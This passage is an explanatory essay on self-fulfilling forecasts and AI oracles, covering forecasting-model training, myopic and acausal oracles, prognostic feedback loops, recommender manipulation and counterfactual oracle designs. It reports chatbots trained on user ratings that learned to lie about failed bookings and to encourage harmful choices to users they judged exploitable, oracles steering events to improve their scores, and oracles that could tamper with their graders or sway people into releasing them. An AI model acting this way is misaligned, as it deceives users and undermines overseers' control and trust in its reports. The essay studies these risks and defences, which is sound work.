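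*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) uses a simpler, related method. A model writes several forecasts for resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using only information available before the outcome. The researchers rank pairs of forecasts by how close they were to the outcome and fine-tune the model on the rankings. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 10%. *FutureWorld* describes a later project that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 resolved Polymarket events, with the negative Brier score as the reward.

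*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 free-form examples and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. For the free-form questions, the reward is the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer, because the Brier score alone gives the model little reason to get a question right when its confidence is low. The forecasting company Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on roughly 10,000 past questions. Its guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, reports that the top AI systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. As forecasts improve, more people will have good reason to act on them.

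*AlphaBet* goes further by training a model to do its own research. It uses 1,028 settled Polymarket events and asks for forecasts at several dates before each one closed, which gives 3,965 tasks. The model can search only articles published by the forecast date. Training cut its Brier score, in the version for questions with several possible answers, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events. *AlphaBet* also used past events to choose which saved version of the model to keep, so live influence played no part in training or in that choice.

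None of these rewards can depend on an answer's effect, because the events ended before the model answered. One mathematical result in *AlphaBet* explicitly assumes that a forecast is independent of the outcome, which is true of its training data. The more familiar risk is that a model recalls outcomes instead of predicting them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may also appear in the text a model learned from.

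*FutureWorld* avoids that risk by asking about the next day. At 20:00 its agents forecast events such as tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas, and the system stores their work. At 20:30 the following day it looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Nobody has to read the forecasts for this loop to work, and if nobody does, they can't affect the outcomes. But if a company sold the forecasts each evening, the loop would reward them based on outcomes they had helped to cause.

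Even then, the training method would matter. *FutureWorld* makes four attempts at each question and uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which rewards each attempt for doing better than the others in its group. All four attempts share one real outcome, which largely cancels the benefit of making that outcome easier to predict, as it does with rival versions that forecast the same events.

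Take the response function *f*(*p*) = 0.95*p* + 0.03 again, and suppose the model makes one attempt at 60% and another at 62%. The expected penalty is 0.2400 for the first attempt if people read it, and 0.2358 for the second if they read that one instead. A method that compared scores from separate occasions would favour 62% by 0.0042, then still higher forecasts, until the model's forecast approached 100%. But when both attempts are scored on the same outcome, the one people read has the lower expected penalty, by about 0.0004. If each is equally likely to be published, these advantages nearly cancel, and training barely moves the forecast in either direction.

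Developers chose this kind of comparison mainly because it makes training simpler and more stable, so they could abandon it without realising that it also helped to hide an incentive. This table summarises how the methods compare:

| Training method | Can an answer's effect change its score? | Does training reward that effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed past records | No | No |
| Gradient updates on live outcomes | Yes, if people act on the answer | No |
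| Keeping the version with the best live record | Yes, if people act on the answer | Yes, when versions affect separate events |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No | No |
| Live reinforcement learning, attempts compared on one outcome | Yes, if people act on the answer | Very little |
| Live reinforcement learning, attempts compared across outcomes | Yes, if people act on the answer | Yes |

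### What past data leave undecided

A "no" in the last column means only that training doesn't reward the predictor for steering, so it may still steer after deployment. Hudson points out that a model could learn to search over possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, or that a model trained entirely on historical data could start using its influence once it learns that it has some. Rubi and Johannes describe several ways predictors with identical records on past events could differ after deployment.

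A factual oracle predicts what will really happen, including the effects of its answer, while a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer had no influence. For the outbreak that has an 80% chance if people expect none, an honest factual oracle would say 50%. A counterfactual oracle would say 80% if it assumed that nobody would hear its answer and people would take no precautions.

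Predicting a counterfactual world doesn't by itself make an oracle consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress their friends.

Another difference is whether the oracle is myopic. A non-myopic oracle might give a worse answer today to get easier or fewer questions later. Past data can't reveal such a plan, because the questions in it are fixed regardless of how the oracle answers.

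Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that many training methods produce myopic oracles by default. One commenter found this obvious and asked why anyone would discuss alternatives. The reply was that myopia is probably the more likely result, but no gradient pushes towards it and nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. The prisoner's dilemma experiment gives reason for caution, because Krueger and colleagues set their learners to value only the present reward and some still learned to invest in the future.

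*AlphaBet* contains a modern example of how small design choices affect whether a predictor learns to use its influence. In one version, the model carries a notebook of its beliefs from one forecast date to the next. What it writes on Monday may help its forecast on Friday, but training rewards Monday's work only for Monday's forecast. *AlphaBet* leaves assigning credit across dates to future work. On settled questions, such credit would only teach the model to take better notes, but if the forecasts were live and influential, it could also reward an early forecast for making the event easier to predict later.

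Myopia alone does not stop an oracle from using its answer to influence the outcome it is predicting. An oracle might also try to make its earlier forecasts come true. Suppose that on Monday it gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning, and on Tuesday a campaign asks it which districts to visit. An oracle that cared only about its expected score at the time of the forecast would have no reason to bias Tuesday's answer, but one that aimed to make Monday's forecast correct would favour advice that helped the candidate win. Both would perform equally well on past data, where an oracle has no chance to influence an outcome after forecasting it.

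The last difference is whether an oracle considers only what its own answer causes, as a causal oracle does, or also what its answer implies about the answers of similar systems, including its own past and future versions. An oracle that does the latter is called acausal. It might accept a worse score today because doing so is evidence that its other versions make similar sacrifices, which would improve its scores overall. Rubi and Johannes warn that this could undo the benefits of myopia. The cooperating Q-learners are a crude illustration, because they valued cooperation that tended to occur alongside good reward but didn't cause it in the same round.

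### Why honesty might be the default

Rubi and Johannes doubt that complete consequence-blindness will arise by default, but they offer one reason for optimism. A predictor trained on past events could learn to report its estimate of each probability, or it could learn to choose the report with the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, both policies give the same answers on past data. But the second policy requires an extra step, because the predictor must estimate the probabilities, as an honest one does, and then calculate which report would score best. If training favours simpler policies, it should favour the honest one.

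When several forecasts would each come true if announced, an honest oracle would not favor any of them and might give whichever it found first.

If this argument is right, a developer may be able to prevent simplification without making the oracle completely blind to consequences, since an honest factual oracle considers the effects of its answer but doesn't rank answers by their scores. The argument is less reassuring for a system trained by reinforcement to pursue scores in many other tasks, because it may already rank answers this way. Honesty might then require an additional rule rather than one fewer.

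### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Demski's *Parable of Predict-O-Matic* prompted a debate in 2019 about whether a predictor would have to recognise itself before it could use its influence. In the story, a cluster of connections inside the system begins to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the cluster because it supplies useful information, even though it sometimes distorts the system's answers for purposes other than accuracy. Such a cluster only has to be accurate enough to survive training, so its goal need not be a predictable world.

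John Maxwell proposed a predictor that lacked this kind of self-awareness. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it wouldn't identify that machine as itself. It would therefore have no reason to choose its answers for their effect on people.

One objection is that training tends to favour compact models. A predictor that learned a detailed description of itself would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its forecasts and once in the description. It could save space by using the machinery for both, which might amount to recognising itself. The reply is that a predictor can use its own machinery to model a system without identifying that system as itself, just as a person can use their own way of thinking to guess what a stranger will do without believing that they are the stranger.

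Both arguments are speculative, but preventing a predictor from learning about itself looks harder now than in 2019. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about language models, and users often tell the models what their forecasts are for.

Maxwell later argued, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, that a predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts even without self-awareness. Besides the predictor that believes in an infallible forecaster, he describes one that simulates the Predict-O-Matic in detail. The simulated machine simulates another, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and gives no forecast. The machine simulating that one predicts what people would do without a forecast, and each machine after it predicts how people would respond to the previous machine's forecast.

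In the outbreak example, each layer would correct the last as Morgenstern's forecaster did, and the answers would converge on 50%. But in the weak bridge example, where no single forecast can be correct, the answers would alternate between 90% and 10%. The final answer, and whether the bridge stays open, would depend on whether the number of layers was odd or even.

The same process can happen through ordinary use. People ask for a forecast, react to it and ask again, and the predictor accounts for their reaction in its next answer. They may keep asking until the answer stops changing, and so find a fixed point without looking for one. Two predictors with no knowledge of themselves could also reach one together if each received the other's forecasts.

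None of these processes favors a predictable fixed point over an unpredictable one. That would happen only if the predictor or a selection process compared answers by their scores.

Developers can partly test for this by describing a hypothetical event to a predictor and asking for the forecast they will publish. The event could have a 40% chance of happening if nobody hears a forecast, and a chance of 0.95*p* + 0.03 if the predictor announces *p*. A counterfactual oracle would answer 40%, an honest factual oracle 60%, and one that optimised its expected Brier score 100%. An answer of 60% would be encouraging, although a capable predictor might recognise the question as a test.

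## Evidence from predictors in use

Hospitals, search engines and traders already act on the output of predictive software, so there is some evidence about what such systems do to the events they predict. It is easy to overstate, because it mixes three different findings:

- Effect: the prediction changed what happened.
- Confirmation: that change made the prediction look more accurate.
- Selection: training, or the people choosing between systems, favoured this system because of the effect.

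In the bank-run example, a forecast alarms depositors and causes the run that confirms it. The worry about oracles depends on selection as well as on this kind of effect.

### Prognoses that confirm themselves

If doctors expect a patient to die, they may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The prognosis goes into the records as correct, whether or not the patient could have survived. If doctors withdraw life support from every patient with that prognosis, none will survive to show that it was wrong.

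In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) gives four conditions for a prognosis to be self-fulfilling. Doctors must believe the prognosis (credibility) and act on it (employment), the patient's outcome must depend on what they do (employment sensitivity), and the predicted outcome must then occur (realization). Mertens also includes cases where the patient would have died anyway and the prognosis changed only how the death came about. Biggs's stricter definition would exclude those, since the outcome would have been the same without the prediction.

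Doctors use some medical scores in ways that could make the predictions self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect the treatment to be futile.

Their main example is hypothetical. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

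In this example, which uses made-up numbers, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. The model predicts 70% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones, which is accurate while everyone gets radiotherapy. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive.

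| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.205 |

The AUC, a standard measure in medicine, is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When everyone gets treatment, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which makes 9,900 pairs. The model ranks the survivor higher in 4,200 of them and ties in 4,500, so the AUC is 6,450/9,900, or 0.65. When the model's predictions determine who gets treatment, 90 patients survive and 110 die, which again makes 9,900 pairs. The model now ranks the survivor higher in 5,600 of them and ties in 3,700, so the AUC rises to 0.75 even though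 20 more patients die.

The Brier score improves for the same reason that the newspaper's AI gained by exaggerating the risk of a bank run. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survive, and this error worsens the score by 0.04. But survival is easier to predict when its chance is 20% than when it is 40%, which improves the score by 0.08.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients and still predict accurately after deployment whenever it leads doctors to withhold a treatment that helps. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 after deployment, without extreme treatment effects. The theory covers a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and the simulations use no patient data. The work is therefore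 good evidence that a hospital can't judge a model's safety by its accuracy, but it doesn't show how often real models cause such harm.

A calibration check would catch the problem in the example, because the model predicts 40% survival and only 20% of patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has either changed no one's treatment or changed treatment only where this makes no difference.

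However, retraining removes the warning. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, it predicts 0%. That forecast is perfectly accurate, and would stay accurate even if better ECMO machines could save these patients, because they wouldn't be offered ECMO.

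A helpful model can instead look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond by giving the patients fluids and hydrocortisone, their blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged its models by their accuracy in use might therefore keep the radiotherapy model and drop the sepsis model.

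That would be selection, and current practice could allow it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance. But neither paper documents a hospital that kept a model because it made deaths easier to predict. Both recommend trials that randomly assign some hospitals or doctors to use a model and compare how patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would reveal the twenty extra deaths.

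### Russell's claim about recommender systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known claim that selection for predictability is already happening. He told the New Statesman that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learned to change users' minds "by making the user more predictable", because it is easier to find things that a predictable person will click on. The companies had expected the algorithms to show people more of what they already liked.

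A recommender might get more clicks by making its users easier to predict. Suppose one reader always wants politics, while another wants politics on a random half of days and sport on the rest. Each clicks 80% of the time on an article they want and never on anything else. A recommender that shows each reader one article a day gets about 80 clicks in 100 days from the first reader and about 40 from the second, so it would get more clicks if it led the second reader to want politics every day.

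But maximising clicks is a different goal from maximising predictability. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worthless to a recommender that maximises clicks, whereas a forecaster scored on accuracy would do as well with that reader as with one who always clicks. So even if Russell is right, the recommender makes people more predictable only as a means to more clicks, and it would make them less predictable if that made them click more.

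In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell says that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", but acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can get the data that would settle the matter. A simpler way for an algorithm to get more clicks is to get better at finding what people already click on. The gain from slowly changing somebody's tastes is delayed and hard to detect among the other reasons people click, so an algorithm would probably learn to exploit existing tastes first.

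Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's algorithm mistakes outrage for interest and chooses posts accordingly. A recommender that does this could fill people's feeds with extreme posts without changing anyone. So more outrage in the feed is not good evidence for Russell's mechanism, in which a recommender changes people to make them easier to predict.

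Simulations support part of the claim. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021), a recommender trained with standard Q-learning on a simple model of media recommendation learned to exploit its ability to shift the simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate such shifts before a recommender is deployed. The method compares the preferences the recommender would produce with safer reference points, including users' initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations. Penalizing departures from these reference points kept the shifts much smaller.

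Like Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, these experiments show that training can reward a recommender for changing people, if people change in the way the simulation assumes. Carroll and colleagues learn how people change from their behaviour instead of specifying it by hand, so their method might work on real data. But it still relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can check that assumption by observing preferences directly.

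### What field experiments on platforms have found

The best measurement of a real system's influence comes from web search, where a search engine's ranking is roughly a prediction of what the user is looking for. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Google's top result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved it down two. Adding adverts or shopping boxes as well raised the loss to 66%. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but there were too few Bing searches to measure it precisely.

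Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can influence its users, and an experiment like this gives a lower bound on it. Google clearly has a lot of this power. Its ranking probably also confirms itself to some extent, because a click on the top result looks like a success for the ranking even when the user clicked mainly because the result was at the top. If a result gets 50 clicks in first place and would get 29 in second, 21 of those 50 clicks are due to its position.

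The experiment provides no evidence about selection, since the researchers chose the rearrangements and Google's algorithm learned nothing from them. Search companies also have a good reason to prevent this kind of selection. A ranking algorithm credited for clicks caused by position will learn less about which results are useful, and a large research literature covers how to correct click data for the effect of position.

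*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary content-moderation campaign intended to promote social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. People continued to use the platform more after the campaign ended. This is strong evidence that a real recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. However, the platform started the change by running the campaign, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommender learned to cause such changes itself.

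*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews research on whether recommendations narrow what people choose. Some studies find that they do, including one on the range of music people listen to. Narrower tastes are easier to predict. Someone who plays eight genres equally often has three bits of entropy in their next choice of genre, while someone who plays four equally often has two. But a recommender can narrow people's tastes just by repeating what they chose last time, even if it isn't rewarded for narrowing them. The review also notes that experiments on real platforms are usually short and limited by what companies allow, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like, but their results depend on their assumptions.

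### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models provide better evidence of selection, although the training doesn't select for predictability. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round the chatbot talked to simulated users, a second language model rated its replies, and training made the well-rated replies more likely.

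Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and it learned to encourage them to give in.

Most real users would presumably not reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would rate it highly. These users had different background descriptions from the rest. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

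The obvious remedies didn't work well either. Ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

This training selected for an effect on people. Each conversation had its own rating, so training credited each reply with the reaction it produced. But the developers rewarded the chatbot for approval. If they had instead scored it on how well it predicted the rating, a certain thumbs-down would have been as good as a certain thumbs-up, and flattery would have raised its score only if it made the rating easier to predict.

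One of the settings is a little closer to an oracle's situation. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The chatbot's advice changed what the simulated users did, and training rewarded it for the result. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and all their users were simulated, but the result makes the fourth premise of the argument about oracles more plausible.

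### AI forecasts that people read and trade on

AI forecasters are now good enough for people to act on what they predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third in a recent season of the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting tournament, and that a startup founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public now lets customers use AI agents to trade on real-world events, or to use prediction-market data as a signal for their other investments. Trades based on an AI's forecast can therefore move a price that people and other AIs treat as a probability.

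It is much less clear whether such prices change events. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that they can, mainly by influencing donors, journalists and party officials, who respond to them more than voters do. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the chance of Biden withdrawing implied by Polymarket's price rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. Biden withdrew in July, but the donors and officials had also watched the debate, so the price might have made no difference.

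Nechepurenko accepts this and writes that establishing an effect requires estimating how much the outcome changes when the price changes. Nobody seems to have measured this quantity, the slope of the response function, for a prediction market's effect on an election.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asks the narrower question of whether AI forecasts influence human ones. Spiro took 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and checked whether the community's forecasts then moved towards what language models would have said. They did, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After correcting for this, a ten-point gap between the community and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.3 to 0.7.

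This result is weak evidence that AI forecasts have no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the community's forecasts from early February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models in the study, so they had little reason to follow the models' forecasts.

Spiro also found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made very similar errors on 568 questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. This result may matter more in future, because people who consult different AIs may get much the same forecast, and if they act on it, they will all push events in the same direction.

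The clearest evidence that a prediction can change people's behavior and be confirmed by that change comes from an experiment with no real predictor. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people a choice based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the person will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The money is already in place when people choose, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more. Even so, more than 40% took only box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% to 26% when they believed the contents were random.

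In a further study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. In half of the conditions the "AI" always predicted that they would take both boxes, and in the other half that they would take only box B. Overall, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The rise has a fairly mundane explanation, though. It came from the people who the AI always predicted would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they got nothing if they took only that box, and many learned to take both. The prediction did bring about the behaviour, but it could have done so by setting the payoffs, without people deferring to the AI.

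Nothing selected the predictions for this effect, but selecting them for accuracy could have favoured it. By the last round, "both boxes" was right about 69% of the time, and "only box B" about half the time. A developer who kept the prediction with the better record would have kept "both boxes", which people had learned to fulfil.

There seems to be no documented case yet of a published or traded AI forecast changing the event it predicted. This is not very reassuring, because such an effect would be hard to notice. To detect it, someone would have to publish forecasts for a random half of a set of similar events, keep the rest private, and compare the outcomes.

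### Which findings each case supports

| Case | Effect | Confirmation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognoses that guide treatment | Likely | In theory and simulations | Possible, but not documented |
| Search rankings | Yes | Likely, but not measured | Not tested |
| Recommender that learned from a campaign | Yes, a lasting one | Not measured | No |
| Simulated recommenders | Yes | Not the main question | Yes, for changing preferences |
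| Chatbots trained on simulated ratings | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, for approval |
| Supposed AI predictions in the box experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published or traded AI forecasts | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

No one has shown selection for predictability outside toy settings. This is roughly what we would expect even if the argument about oracles is right, because most developers still train forecasting models on events that are already settled, which forecasts cannot influence. Recommenders would provide a better test, since they learn from live behaviour every day. A platform could test Russell's claim that recommenders make users more predictable by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained to maximise clicks over several months and others to one trained only on the next click. It would then show both groups the same randomly chosen articles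 and check whether the first group's clicks had become easier to predict.

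## Scoring the oracle only on answers nobody reads

A predictor can improve its score by influencing an event only if people react to its answer and developers then score that same answer. Training on settled events prevents this, but the records go out of date. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to keep learning from live events without rewarding influence. Their counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

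### How the design works

Suppose a health service asks such an oracle for the chance of an outbreak this winter.

1. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small, say 1%.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
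4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the winter is over, checks whether there was an outbreak and scores the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer, but the counterfactual oracle gains nothing by giving it, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

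The random choice of whether to score an answer has to come after the oracle gives it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which describes almost the same procedure. If the learner can't predict the choice, the scored answers are a random sample of all its answers, so it can't behave well only on the scored ones. An oracle that knew which answers people would read would have no reason to make them accurate, since those answers always earn zero. Christiano thinks a less demanding method would usually be enough, but finds it reassuring that a robust version exists.

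### Why the honest forecast scores best

Let *I* be 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Let *F* be 1 if there is an outbreak and 0 if there isn't, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. If *S* is a proper scoring rule, with higher scores better, the reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

If the device hides answers with probability *h*, the expected reward is

*h* × (expected score when the answer is hidden) + (1 − *h*) × 0

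The oracle can't change *h*, so it does best by maximising its expected score in the hidden cases. Let *q* be the chance of an outbreak when nobody reads the answer. With the negative of the Brier score as *S*, the expected score in those cases is

−*q*(1 − *q*) − (*q* − *o*)²

The expected score depends on the uncertainty of the outcome and the square of the misreport, as it does for an ordinary oracle. Because nobody reads the answer, it can't change the uncertainty. The oracle can only reduce the misreport, which is zero when *o* = *q*, so its best answer is the honest forecast for the unread case.

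The same reasoning covers quantities such as prices, where the best answer is the expected value given that nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if the oracle said nothing. If people see a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. (The self-fulfilling forecast for it is 10.5.)

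A small neural network was trained only on the hidden cases. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have an average squared error of about 19 on them, because every company makes 1.3 times what the oracle announces. The experiment illustrates the algebra, but the network was far too simple to show whether a system that could manipulate people would behave the same way.

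### The influence diagram

In the influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2019, an oracle can have an incentive to influence a stock price if a path runs from the price to its reward. It has the means to do so if a path runs from its answer to the price. They draw one diagram for each result of the random choice:

Answer read: answer → stock price (the reward is always zero)

Answer hidden: answer → reward ← stock price

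The price affects the oracle's reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't move the price. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by using its answer to influence the price, even though answers that people read can move it.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues draw a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world, but its reward depends on a counterfactual world where nobody reads it. The diagram has no arrow from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

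These diagrams are reliable only if they include every path by which an answer could affect the reward. The grading system is a physical machine, and an answer that corrupted it would affect the reward through a path the diagram omits. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, suggests keeping the answer in protected storage and grading it with a very simple calculation of its distance from the truth, which should make tampering much harder. As noted in the discussion below the post, however, an oracle trained to reduce its real error and one trained to reduce its recorded error behave identically until there is a chance to tamper, so good behaviour in training can't be used to distinguish them.

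### Hiding one answer in a hundred

Suppose that health services ask 10,000 questions about outbreaks like the one described earlier. The chance of each outbreak is 80% if people take no precautions and 0.8 − 0.6*p* if the oracle announces *p*. With a 1% hiding rate, the oracle gets about 100 scored answers, and usually between 80 and 120. Once it has learned to forecast the unread case, the results look like this:

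| | Hidden answers | Answers people read |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9,900 |
| Oracle's forecast | 80% | 80% |
| Actual chance of an outbreak | 80% | 32% |
| Expected outbreaks | 80 | 3,168 |
| Average Brier score | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The forecast is exactly right when nobody reads it and 48 points too high when somebody does, but it may still be the more useful forecast. An oracle that predicted what would happen once people had read its forecast would announce 50%. People would then take fewer precautions, and there would be 4,950 outbreaks across the 9,900 published answers instead of 3,168.

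The error is much smaller in some cases where people follow the forecast instead of resisting it. In the earlier example, an event has a 40% chance if nobody hears a forecast and a chance of 0.95*p* + 0.03 if the oracle announces *p*. Announcing the counterfactual forecast of 40% therefore makes the real chance 41%.

The 100 regions that get no warning because their answers are hidden can expect 80 outbreaks, compared with 32 if they had been warned. Hiding a smaller share of answers would reduce this harm but slow the oracle's learning. If the oracle had to estimate the 80% outbreak rate from 100 similar outcomes alone, its standard error would be 4 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 1,600 hidden answers, or 160,000 questions in total. Rubi and Johannes also list expense and delay as drawbacks of the design. Developers could save time by training the oracle on past records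 first, then using the hidden cases to correct for whatever has changed since.

A low hiding rate also makes the incentive to be accurate very weak. Misreporting a probability by ten percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 when the answer is hidden, but by only 0.0001 when averaged over all questions. That is enough if the oracle has no other motive. But the design works only if the oracle is myopic, because one that cared about its future scores could distort some of the 9,900 answers people read, to steer readers towards asking easier questions.

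### Predicting the unread case in other ways

The original design gives the oracle a reward to maximise, which many predictors don't have. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the design to a system that only predicts the next item in a series of observations. Whenever the device hides a prediction, it adds a special symbol to the record. The system always predicts what would come next if the symbol were there, even when people will read the prediction.

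Armstrong argues that a counterfactual forecast is easier to understand than an ordinary forecast of an event that the forecast affects. A self-fulfilling forecast could take almost any value unless one already knows how people will respond, whereas a counterfactual forecast is an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had seen it. Users can also measure the predictor's influence by comparing its forecasts with and without the symbol. For the outbreak, an honest predictor would give 80% with the symbol and 50% without it. A large gap is a warning that publishing the forecast will affect the outcome.

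In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman hides answers only inside the oracle's planning model. The oracle learns how the real world works, then builds a model of a world in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that would be most accurate in that modeled world. Real users see every answer, so every region still gets its warning.

The drawback is that the real screen is never blank, so the oracle has no direct evidence of what people do when they see a blank one. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to a different question, since that answer would have told them as little about this question as a blank screen. This is reasonable when the two questions are unrelated, but somebody has to judge whether they are. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design gets the evidence directly, from the cases where the answer is hidden.

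### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper also proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list that its users have checked in advance. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the protection comes from limiting how much the oracle can tell them. For longer lists, users would estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only answers shorter than that.

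For example, the list could contain the *n* companies on a stock exchange, and the question could be which will perform best next week. If the company the oracle picks ranks *r*th, the reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

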